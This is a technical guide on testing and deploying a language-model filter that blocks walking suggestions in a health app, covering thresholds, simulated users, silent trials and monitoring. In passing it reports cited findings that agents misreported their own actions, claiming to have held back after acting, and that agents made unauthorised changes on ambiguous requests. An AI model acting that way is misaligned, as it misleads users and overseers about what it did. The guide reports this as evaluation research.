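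*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had language models do this calculation themselves. The model estimated how likely each possible intention was, predicted the user's answers to several questions, and asked the most valuable question if its expected gain exceeded the penalty for asking. In 18 of 20 conditions, this did at least as well as the best alternative, including confidence thresholds tuned separately for each task. Telling the model to ask when needed gave inconsistent results. But in a guessing game with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method did worse than the best alternative at the two highest penalties. At the highest, it scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0. The method could have the same problem in a messaging app whose users tire of questions easily.

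Too many questions can also make the final answer worse. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), models answered ambiguous questions from a simulated user. On one set, a strategy based on asking for clarification lengthened conversations from 1.9 to 4.2 turns and lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 59.8%. The models made fewer wrong assumptions, but they repeated questions and asked irrelevant ones. A fixed question with two possible answers avoids most of these problems.

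To test follow-up questions, an evaluator must add a third option to the simulator besides allowing and blocking. The simulated person should sometimes answer wrongly or not at all, perhaps more often when they can't walk. Each question should also add a little to habituation, because it is an interruption too. If questions added no habituation and the answers were always right, asking every day would always be the best policy.

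### Whether models ask or hold back by themselves

Tests suggest that language models are poor at deciding when to ask for clarification, although leaving that decision to them would be simpler. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. The answer to "Who played Annie?", for example, depends on the film version. When the task was to answer, the models asked a clarifying question in only 0.2% to 4.9% of responses to ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages never raised these rates and usually lowered them.

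When asked instead to judge whether each question was ambiguous, nine of the ten models flagged 55% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't act on it. But the recognition was weak, because the models also flagged many clear questions. GPT-4.1 flagged 76% of the ambiguous questions and 52% of the clear ones. The ten models' accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of question, ranged from 51% to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked for clarification most often, did so slightly more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones.

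Telling models to ask about unclear requests helps only partly. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 models handled email, calendar and support-ticket tasks and were told to ask a short question if a request was ambiguous. One request was to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when there were two with that subject. The models acted without asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous cases, ranging from 20% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62% for DeepSeek V3.2. Some of these may not be real errors, since human annotators agreed that a question was necessary in only 10 of 13 such tasks. A stricter policy of confirming before acting cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but lowered their task completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points.

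*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures both sides of this trade-off with 263 pairs of tasks for AI agents. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other differs by a single change, such as a missing detail or a contradiction, that should make the agent refuse or ask. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random whether to act scores at most 25%.

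The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out and 59.1% of those where they should hold back. Scores for pairs involving an ambiguous action ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 53% for GLM-5. Models that were better at completing tasks weren't generally better at holding back.

The scoring behind these figures is somewhat stricter than a message filter needs. Liu and colleagues counted it as a failure when the agent withheld the action without refusing or asking, which happened in 17.8% of the runs where it should have held back. A message filter that did the same would have blocked correctly. The paired design does suit message filters well. An evaluator could pair "My knee is sore but I've already been to the shops" with "My knee is sore and I can't manage the stairs", and give credit only when the filter allows one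 message and blocks the other, so a filter that reacts only to the word "sore" would get no credit.

Frontier models have changed since these tests, so the rates are a reason to test a filter but can't be used to predict how it will behave. Until the filter has been tested, it is safer for the app to decide when to ask, using the model's probability and the rule above.

### Changing the prompt

A new prompt is easy to try and places no burden on participants. In July 2025, Karine and Marlin compared three prompts, all with Llama 3 8B as the filter. The full prompt combined the background, the person's description, the reasoning questions and the recent history. The second left out the history, and the third left out both the history and the reasoning questions.

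Each version of the prompt was run five times in each of the eight combinations of walking pattern and penalty. The full prompt had the highest median reward in six of the eight combinations, and another version beat it in only one.

This is some evidence that the prompts affect reward. If all three were equally good and the settings were independent, a prompt picked in advance would come first in at least six settings only about 2% of the time. But with five runs per setting, each median depends heavily on one or two trials, so the comparison can't show how large the advantage is or in which settings it holds. No prompt included the history without the reasoning questions, or either without the background.

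The larger problem is that extra wrong blocks can also raise the reward. To find out which prompt best helps the model interpret the descriptions, an evaluator should save a few hundred days from the trials, run all three prompts on them, and count the right and wrong allows and blocks for each prompt.

Other additions to the prompt are worth trying, such as the base rate, the date of the description, and whether a busy person should get a message, though even the best prompt leaves the unavoidable error. The evaluator should choose a prompt using one set of descriptions and report its error rates on another. The evaluator should also count both kinds of error again for each new prompt, because one new prompt changed the student adviser's bias from too much action to too little.

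### Setting a threshold from the costs

A filter that outputs only "send" or "don't send" doesn't show how confident the model was. If the model outputs a probability instead, the study team can decide how cautious the app should be without rewriting the prompt.

The threshold follows from the same two average losses as the rule for asking. The app should block when $qL > (1-q)G$, which means when

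$$q > \frac{G}{L+G}$$

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. With the figures from the branching example, the app should block above 14% for the person at high risk of quitting and above 74% for the person at low risk.

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that when the model gives a 20% chance that the person can't walk, this is true in about 20% of cases. A simulator makes this easy to check because it can supply any number of labelled cases. If the probabilities are consistently too high or too low, the evaluator can fit a correction on some of the descriptions and test it on others.

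The evaluator also has to adjust the model's probability for the share of cannot-walk days in the population, $s$. For example, a model calibrated on equal numbers of descriptions from each state might give an 80% chance that the writer of some sentence can't walk, which is odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying those odds by $s/(1-s)$ gives a probability of 57% when $s$ is 25% and 18% when $s$ is 5.3%. With a threshold of 20%, the app should block the message in the first population and send it in the second.

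### A cost-based threshold in practice

*PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold like this for assistants that offer help without being asked. A model estimates the probability $p_n$ that the person needs help and the probability $p_a$ that they would accept an offer. If $C_{FA}$ is the cost of an unwanted offer and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a missed one, speaking costs $(1-p_a)\,C_{FA}$ on average and silence costs $p_a\,p_n\,C_{FN}$. The assistant should therefore speak when

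$$p_a \ge \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA} + p_n\,C_{FN}}$$

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50% when the person certainly needs help and 80% when there is only a 25% chance that they do. When $p_a$ is within 0.1 of the threshold, the model reasons longer before deciding. This happened in about 11% of cases, so the extra reasoning added little delay.

Fu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on selected examples from a larger one, DeepSeek-R1, and tested both on 233 recorded moments of people coding, writing and going about daily life. Three language models judged by majority vote whether help was needed and welcome. The trained model had an F1 score of 86.6%, compared with 83.3% for DeepSeek-R1. Fu and colleagues also report a "false-alarm rate" of 22.9%, down from 27.6%, but this is the share of offers that were unwanted, not how often the assistant spoke when it should have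 stayed silent.

The counts in the lower half of this table are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy in the upper half.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-8B with PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 72.35% | 77.05% |
| Recall | 98.12% | 98.88% |
| Accuracy | 72.96% | 76.39% |
| Welcome offers | 157 | 178 |
| Unwanted offers | 60 | 53 |
| Missed chances to help | 3 | 2 |
| Right to stay silent | 13 | 0 |

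By these counts, the trained model offered help at 231 of the 233 moments and was wrong both times it stayed silent. It scored higher because people would have welcomed more of its offers, not because it held back at the right times. Scores from a separate evaluation by human experts imply almost the same pattern, with one correct silence out of 60.

A mistake in the formula may explain this. According to an appendix, the threshold is $p_n C_{FN} / (C_{FA} + p_n C_{FN})$, and all reported results used this version. With equal costs and a 25% chance that the person needs help, this formula gives a threshold of 20% instead of 80%. The assistant would therefore speak more readily when the person was less likely to need help.

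The same mistake makes another result hard to interpret. Before any special training, a fixed threshold of 50% gave an F1 score of 80.7%, compared with 70.3% for a threshold based on costs and need, and 46.8% for one based on costs alone. Fu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to poorly calibrated probabilities, which is plausible, but the wrong formula could also have lowered them. Calibrating the trained model cut the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies from 21.5% to 12.2% for need and from 13.2% to 7.4% for acceptance, but raised the model's F1 score by less than one point.

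The threshold's derivation is still sound, since it only compares two average losses. But PRISM provides little evidence that a cost-based threshold improves decisions in practice. Anyone who builds one into a message filter should count the decisions on each side of the threshold and check that raising the cost of a wrong allow produces more blocks. That check would probably have caught the error here.

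### Choosing what to do with unclear text

Sometimes the app has no useful probability because the description is a single word, the person didn't answer the follow-up question, or the model's reply is unreadable. The app then needs a default, and the same threshold determines whether to allow or block. With no information about the person, the chance that they can't walk is the base rate $s$. Blocking is the better default if $s > G/(L+G)$, that is, if a wrong allow is more than $(1-s)/s$ times as bad as a wrong block.

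The table applies this to the four walking settings. The last two columns use the stakes from the branching example. For someone at high risk of quitting, a wrong allow was about six times as bad as a wrong block, and for someone at low risk it was about a third as bad.

| Share of cannot-walk days | Block by default if a wrong allow is at least this many times as bad | Default at high risk of quitting | Default at low risk of quitting |
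|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 1.7 | Block | Allow |
| 25% | 3 | Block | Allow |
| 9.1% | 10 | Allow | Allow |
| 5.3% | 18 | Allow | Allow |

"When in doubt, don't send" is therefore a poor rule for a mostly healthy population unless a wrong message does great harm. It may well be right for a study of people recovering from surgery. If people reply less often when they can't walk, someone who doesn't answer is more likely to be unable to walk than the base rate implies, and the evaluator should use the higher probability.

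Blocking is usually the safer choice for an AI agent that can delete files or transfer money, because a wrong action may be permanent and a wrong block often causes only a short delay. The agent's own judgement may not reflect this difference. In tests by Liu and colleagues, models correctly held back in 58.5% of tasks that would change something and 61.8% of tasks that only required a report. In rare cases, the agent took the action and then told the user that it had held back. Blocking should therefore be the default in the app's ordinary code, where the model can't override it.

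One way to reduce these errors is to let the model answer "send", "don't send" or "unclear", and have the app apply the default to every "unclear". The model may use that answer too often, as the older models did when they called about half of all clear questions ambiguous. If it marks 40% of clear descriptions as unclear, the app will apply the default in many cases where the description was enough to decide. An evaluator should report how often the model answers "unclear" on descriptions that human readers find easy.

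### Training a classifier on the simulator's labels

The remedy that takes the most work is to replace the general-purpose language model with a small classifier trained on the simulator's descriptions and hidden states. The classifier would run quickly with little compute, and its probabilities would be easy to calibrate. It could also learn from the description's age and the person's recent steps. In the student-advising study, Atkinson's trained systems matched the scoring rule far more often than most of the language models.

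The classifier may learn how ChatGPT phrases things rather than what makes people unable to walk. Of the 20 can-walk descriptions that Karine and Marlin print, 15 contain "feel" or "feeling", and the other five begin with "I'm in" or "I'm doing". Only three of the 20 cannot-walk descriptions have any of these features. A rule that sends a message whenever one of them appears gets 37 of the 40 right, or 92.5%. The sample is small and the rule was fitted to it after the fact, but its score is similar to Gemma 2's 91.8% in the full reading test. The rule doesn't consider whether the person can walk, so it would send a message to someone who wrote "I feel a sharp pain in my knee".

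A trained classifier would find such patterns automatically, but it could also memorise that "I am dealing with anxiety" always means "cannot walk" in this simulator. It would then appear to resolve an ambiguity that no reader could resolve. Training and testing on the same 1,000 texts would let even a lookup table score 100%.

The evaluator can test whether the classifier relies on the simulator's phrasing by keeping whole groups of paraphrases out of the training data. A stricter test uses descriptions from a different language model, and the best uses descriptions from real people. Pairs with similar wording but different meanings, such as "I feel fine to walk" and "I feel too ill to walk", also test for this. If the classifier scores well on familiar texts but poorly on these pairs, the study should keep the general-purpose model, which at least has never trained on the simulator's lists.

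The yes-or-no question could supply real labels. Each time a participant answers it and also writes a comment, the study gains a real description labelled by the person who wrote it. A trial the size of ADAPT, with 75 participants and 216 message days each, has 16,200 mornings when this could happen. If participants answered and commented on half of them, the trial would produce about 8,100 labelled descriptions. Many would come from the same people in similar words, so the classifier should be tested on participants whose descriptions were not used to train it.

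## Deciding whether to deploy and what to watch afterwards

No published trial appears to have tested a language model that vetoes a learned policy's messages to real people. Karine and Marlin name a study with human participants as the next step for their method. In *Toward a Smartphone-Based and Conversational Agent–Delivered Just-in-Time Adaptive Holistic Lifestyle Intervention*, a two-week study of older adults with early cognitive decline, a chatbot asked people directly whether they were available and willing, and suggested an activity only if they said yes, so the system did not have to interpret free text. Hofer, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, collected free text every day from 54 people over four weeks, but their language model used it to write messages and never to withhold one.

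A team that wants to deploy a message filter has to work out how much of a simulated result will hold for real users.

### What carries over from the simulator

Faults found in the simulator usually occur in real use too. If the app records the proposed message instead of the one it sent, or the filter allows a walk after "I twisted my ankle", the same will happen with real users. Good results are less certain to hold in real use because they depend on choices the simulator's designers made.

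The base rate is the easiest of these to replace. Once the team has measured the real share of cannot-walk days, it can recalculate how many blocks will be right. To update the simulated step totals, however, the team has to run those trials again.

The wording of the descriptions is a bigger problem. Each description that Karine and Marlin print is one short statement about one topic. In the study by Hofer and colleagues, a participant recalled writing a whole paragraph on some days and covering about four different things in one entry. Others wrote about anxiety, overwork or the death of a relative. An entry that covers several topics can contain both a reason to walk and a reason not to, and the reading test included no entries like that.

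Real people also skip days. Hofer and colleagues enrolled 93 people, of whom 54 completed at least one daily assessment and 28 completed the final questionnaire. The 54 rated 941 messages, about 62% of the 1,512 they would have rated if they had taken part every day. If people replied at that rate regardless of their state, the filter would be using an outdated "feeling fine" reply on about 32% of cannot-walk days in the 25% setting, compared with 55% at a reply rate of 30%.

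The simulator also assumes that a wrong message does harm and that silence never raises disengagement risk. But some of the nine people Hofer and colleagues interviewed resented getting a generic reply to something personal, and one said, "I gave this whole message for like nothing." Participants rated the prewritten messages 2.6 to 2.8 out of 5 for helpfulness and the language model's messages 3.8 to 3.9. With a veto filter, someone who reports a twisted ankle gets no reply. A fixed acknowledgement, such as "Thanks for telling us, no walking suggestion today", might help and would leave researchers in control of the wording.

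### How simulated users differ from real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language-model simulators on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customers' requests about flights and shop orders. People and simulators played the customers in the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

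Most of the general-purpose simulators made the tasks easier because they tended to supply all the details at once and stay polite when the agent made mistakes. Short turns made up 29% of what people wrote but only 1% of what GPT-4o wrote. Replies such as "meh" or "not really" may be the hardest for a message filter to interpret, and a generator that writes like GPT-4o would seldom produce them.

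A better model or prompt doesn't reliably make simulated users more realistic. Outside the GPT series, more capable models weren't consistently more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt to reflect their findings, some of its behaviors became more like people's, but its overall similarity score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

When the benchmark's scoring rule marked a conversation as a failure, people judged it successful 70.6% of the time, and they judged 33% of the conversations it marked as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The messaging simulator's rule could also differ from users' own judgments of whether a message suits them, which is a good reason to get labels from the people who write the descriptions.

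The 14-point gap in success rates comes from long conversations in which paid participants played assigned customers, so it can't simply be subtracted from a filter's accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the findings may not extend to clinical settings. Still, the simulator plausibly overstates the filter's accuracy too, because its cheerful can-walk descriptions are easier to judge than "stiff from yesterday but going out anyway".

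A second comparison used conversations that people had started for their own purposes. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) took samples of 5,000 real conversations with AI assistants and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. They grouped the conversations by user behavior and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread over the groups, with 0 meaning identical. On coding tasks, two sets of real users scored 0.028 when compared with each other, while the closest simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.246 against real users. Gemini rarely wrote terse, businesslike messages and added greetings and thanks that real users left out.

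Drawing conversations at random from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 lowered the score to 0.226, but mixing two simulators that behaved alike didn't help. This supports drawing descriptions from several different generators, although most of the gap will probably remain.

Mehri and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell real users from simulated ones, and it was right 91% to 99.6% of the time. An evaluator could do the same with real and generated descriptions from people in the same state. Accuracy near 50% would mean the classifier could not tell them apart. High accuracy would show that the texts differ, but only testing the filter can show whether the difference affects its decisions.

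Language models can also simulate the user's reaction to a message, which the messaging simulator calculates from fixed equations. Albers, de Groot and colleagues tested this in *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025), using real data from three studies on quitting smoking and one on mental well-being. They had five open-weight models predict how a user in a given state would respond to an action. Policies learned from these predictions did better than the worst possible policy or random choice, but only one combination of model and study matched a policy learned from the real data.

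People given the same prediction task did about as well as the best models Albers and colleagues tested. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Between 40 and 200 real observations per action gave more accurate estimates than any of the models or the human raters. For the messaging app's four actions, that would be 160 to 800 observations in total. A small study could collect these, although rare events such as quitting would need more.

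### Retesting on real descriptions

Before the filter affects anyone, the team can collect descriptions from people like those who will use the app. Each person describes how they are, then says whether a suggestion to go for a walk would suit them that day. The team runs every candidate filter and the keyword rule on these texts and counts both kinds of error.

The number of descriptions needed depends on the base rate, which is how often people can't walk. If the filter makes no wrong allows on 150 cannot-walk descriptions, its wrong-allow rate for that state is below about 2% with 95% confidence. Collecting those 150 takes about 600 descriptions in total if people can't walk on 25% of days, and about 2,800 if the figure is 5.3%. The team could collect them sooner by recruiting more people with recent injuries, provided it reports error rates separately for people who can and can't walk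 and doesn't use this sample to estimate the base rate.

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing systems broadly in simulation, then checking the results with people on a smaller set that includes easy and hard cases. The check should show whether the systems' ranking stays the same. If Gemma 2 still blocks fewer suitable messages than Llama 3 8B, the simulator was useful for choosing between them, even if both make more errors on real text.

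### Running the filter silently

The next step is to run the filter beside a live policy without letting it block anything. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines silent evaluation as testing a model on new cases in its intended setting without affecting patients' care. Adelaide University's announcement of the review, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), reports huge variation in how researchers run such trials and a lack of clear guidance, so teams have to settle many of the details themselves.

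In the messaging app, the policy sends messages as usual while the app records what the filter would have done. In the evening, the app asks whether the morning's suggestion suited the person or, if none came, whether one would have. The answers show the filter's error rates and the base rate on days when the policy proposes a message. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* notes that data from a silent trial like this reflect the real mix of cases, which earlier data may not. The records also show how often descriptions are missing, how old they are, and how often the model's answer is late or unreadable.

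A silent run is also the best chance to measure the harm of a wrong message. Once the filter is on, it stops most messages to people who can't walk, so the team learns little about how they react. During the silent run, some of these people get a message and some don't, partly because Thompson sampling chooses at random. If the app stores the probability of each choice, the team can compare how often the two groups ignore later messages or quit. Quitting is rare, so the estimate will be rough, but still better than choosing between 0.05 and 0.4 without data.

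During the silent run, people who report an injury may still get a walking suggestion. The app should tell participants that it doesn't yet act on what they write, and give them a button that stops messages for the day. The run should last only as long as the planned sample requires.

A silent run also can't show whether blocking helps. *High Time for Pathology AI* similarly says that a silent run can test a diagnostic tool for accuracy and technical failures but can't show whether it saves pathologists time. In the messaging app, the policy hasn't yet learned with the filter blocking messages. People may also write differently once they notice that "I'm tired" stops the messages.

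### A small trial with limits fixed in advance

The filter starts to block messages in a small trial, where the team should randomly assign each person to the app with or without it for the whole trial. Habituation and disengagement build up over weeks, so a person who switched versions would carry the effects of one into the other. The group without the filter shouldn't have to write descriptions that the app ignores, so that the comparison includes the effort of writing them.

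A trial of this size is mainly for catching serious problems early, and it won't measure a modest gain in steps precisely. The team should set a separate limit for each type of error before the trial starts. For example, if it will accept a wrong-allow rate of 2%, it could pause the trial after six wrong allows among the first 100 messages the policy proposes to people who later confirm they couldn't walk. A filter with a true rate of 2% would reach six only about 1.5% of the time, while one with a true rate of 10% would do so about 94% of the time. These figures treat errors as independent, so repeated verdicts on one old description should count once.

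The team can set the limit for wrong blocks with the break-even rule, using the base rate and harm measured in the silent run. If that limit is 33%, the team could pause at 45 wrong blocks among the first 100 proposals to people who could walk. A filter with a true wrong-block rate of 33% would reach 45 about 1% of the time. Runs of errors need a separate limit. After two confirmed wrong allows in a row, the app could stop messaging that person until they write again.

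One trial may not be enough. *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention*, a protocol for the pain-management app Wysa, describes a planned series of trials of app notifications, in which the results of each trial and interviews with users inform the next. A filter team could do the same, for example by adding a follow-up question only after a first trial shows which descriptions cause problems.

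### Results that should stop deployment

Some results are serious enough to stop deployment even if the average step count looks good:

- A keyword rule or a single yes-or-no question does as well as the language model on real descriptions.
- The filter repeatedly allows messages after plain reports of injury or illness. A low average error rate doesn't excuse this, because these are the cases it exists to catch.
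- The wrong-block rate could plausibly exceed the break-even limit, given the uncertainty in both numbers. The team needs a better filter or more data.
- The simulated benefit depends on a harsh penalty for wrong messages, and the silent run finds that people mostly ignore such messages.
- Many descriptions are missing or out of date, so the filter has no current evidence for a large share of its decisions.
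- More people quit, or stop writing descriptions, with the filter than without it.

If the small trial ends without any of these, the team can enlarge it in steps and keep the same limits.

### Estimating the base rate from the block rate

After deployment, the app knows how many messages the filter blocked but not how many people could walk. If the filter's error rates are known, the block rate gives an estimate. Let $B$ be the share of proposed messages that the filter blocks, $s$ the share that would reach someone who can't walk, $m$ the wrong-allow rate and $b$ the wrong-block rate. Blocks come from both groups, so

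$$B = (1-m)\,s + b\,(1-s)$$

and solving for $s$ gives

$$s = \frac{B-b}{1-m-b}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula and traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Suppose the filter blocks 40% of messages and has Llama 3 8B's error rates from the reading test, so that it blocks 99.4% of messages to people who can't walk and 23.2% of messages to people who can. Then

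$$s = \frac{0.400-0.232}{0.994-0.232} = \frac{0.168}{0.762} \approx 0.22$$

About 22% of the proposed messages would have reached someone who couldn't walk. Of every 1,000 proposals, the filter blocked about 219 correctly and 181 wrongly. Without the correction, the team might have thought 40% of its participants were unwell.

The estimate is uncertain because the block rate and the error rates all come from samples. With 1,000 independent decisions and 500 test descriptions for each state, the 95% interval runs from about 17% to 28%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for calculating intervals when the error rates are estimates. Decisions from the same participant resemble each other, so the team should resample whole participants, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resampled whole papers when comparing their reviews.

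### When the correction fails

The correction fails badly if the filter's error rates are different on real descriptions. The next table varies only the wrong-block rate, with the block rate fixed at 40% and the wrong-allow rate at 0.6%.

| True wrong-block rate | Implied share of cannot-walk cases | Blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 63% |
| 23.2% | 22% | 55% |
| 27% | 18% | 45% |
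| 35% | 8% | 19% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% |

If real people mention small complaints on days when they can walk, the wrong-block rate could easily be 35%. The team would then estimate that the person couldn't walk in 22% of cases, when the true figure was 8%. They would also conclude that most blocks were right, when four in five were wrong. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) therefore limits the correction to cases where the test data represent the people being studied. Error rates from ChatGPT's descriptions don't meet that condition, but those from the silent run may, at least at first.

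A weak filter makes the estimate unstable. If it blocks 60% of cannot-walk cases and 50% of can-walk cases, the estimate's denominator is the difference, 0.1, so a one-point error in the overall block rate moves the estimate by ten points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that intervals can widen sharply in this case.

The formula can also give a negative share. With Llama 3 8B's error rates, this happens whenever the block rate is below 23.2%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets such estimates to zero. Keeping the negative number as well is better for monitoring, because a clearly negative result over many decisions means the assumed error rates are wrong.

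No formula helps if the filter never blocks anything. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language-model judges of transaction agents in production, includes a case where the judge flagged no defects, so there was nothing to correct. It also warns against mixing units. A filter's error rate per description may differ from its rate per message because some descriptions stay active longer than others.

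The best protection is to keep collecting labels. The app could choose 5% of message days at random and ask in the evening whether a walking suggestion suited the person that day. In a trial the size of ADAPT, that makes 810 questions, or about 11 per person. If people answer 60% of them, the team gets 486 labels. If 22% of those are cannot-walk cases, there would be about 107, and finding no wrong allows among them would put the wrong-allow rate for such cases below about 3%. People who can't walk may reply less often, so the app should repeat an unanswered question the next day.

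### Monitoring the rest of the system

Wrong messages can have causes other than misread descriptions. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives guidelines based on two trials of apps with learned policies. For 70 days, Oralytics encouraged 79 dental patients to brush their teeth well. MiWaves aimed to reduce cannabis use among 122 young adults over 30 days. In both, the policy decided twice a day whether to send a prompt, and neither used a language model as a filter.

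Trella and colleagues sort problems by severity and recommend preparing a fallback procedure that takes over when something breaks. The last column of this table applies their categories to a message filter.

| Severity | Meaning | Example for a message filter |
|---|---|---|
| Red | The problem harms people's experience or the usefulness of the data, and needs urgent repair | The filter reads one person's description and blocks or allows another person's message |
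| Yellow | A technical failure stops the algorithm from learning or choosing actions properly | The language model doesn't answer, so the app uses its default |
| Green | The records lack something that later analysis will need | Nobody has noted on which days the app used the default |

The faults in both trials were mostly ordinary software failures. Early in the Oralytics trial, staff noticed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The policy was working, but another part of the system hadn't waited long enough for the schedules and had sent some people blank ones. The policy's software also crashed twice, and the app used a schedule it had saved earlier. On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the policy's records weren't updated, and one person received the decision meant for another. MiWaves also ran out of computer memory twice, and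 the developers then added an automatic warning. Checks for an unreasonable number of prompts found no problems in either trial.

A simulator with one person and no network would miss all of these. The mix-up between participants counted as yellow in MiWaves, but it should be red when a filter is used, because an injured person could get a walking message based on someone else's good mood.

The fallbacks need changing too. Oralytics used its saved schedule when communication failed, and both trials could fall back on sending a prompt with 50% probability. Neither fallback accounts for an injury that someone reported that morning. If the filter is unavailable, the app should use the default that the team chose based on the base rate and the harm from each kind of error. It should also keep a simple stop button that works without the language model.

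The guidelines' yellow category covers technical failures, and Trella and colleagues explicitly exclude changes in the population or its data. A filter that answers promptly but misreads a third of the descriptions would raise no yellow alert. Trella and colleagues acknowledge that language models need additional monitoring because their output can vary.

MiWaves sent staff a daily summary of how often each person had received a prompt over the past week. A filter team could add each person's block rate, the age of their latest description, and their answers to the evening questions. It should also track the overall block rate. With 500 independent decisions a week and a usual block rate of 40%, chance alone would rarely take the weekly rate outside 33% to 47%. Decisions from the same person aren't independent, so the team should widen that range to match the variation it saw in the silent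 run.

A change in the block rate could come from a flu outbreak, a new way of writing among users, or an update to the language model. To tell these apart, the team can run the filter every week on the same few hundred saved descriptions with known answers. If its verdicts change by more than they do between identical runs, the model or the prompt has changed, and the team should go back to the previous version or pause the filter. Otherwise, the team can use the evening answers to check whether more people are unable to walk or the filter is misreading new kinds of text.
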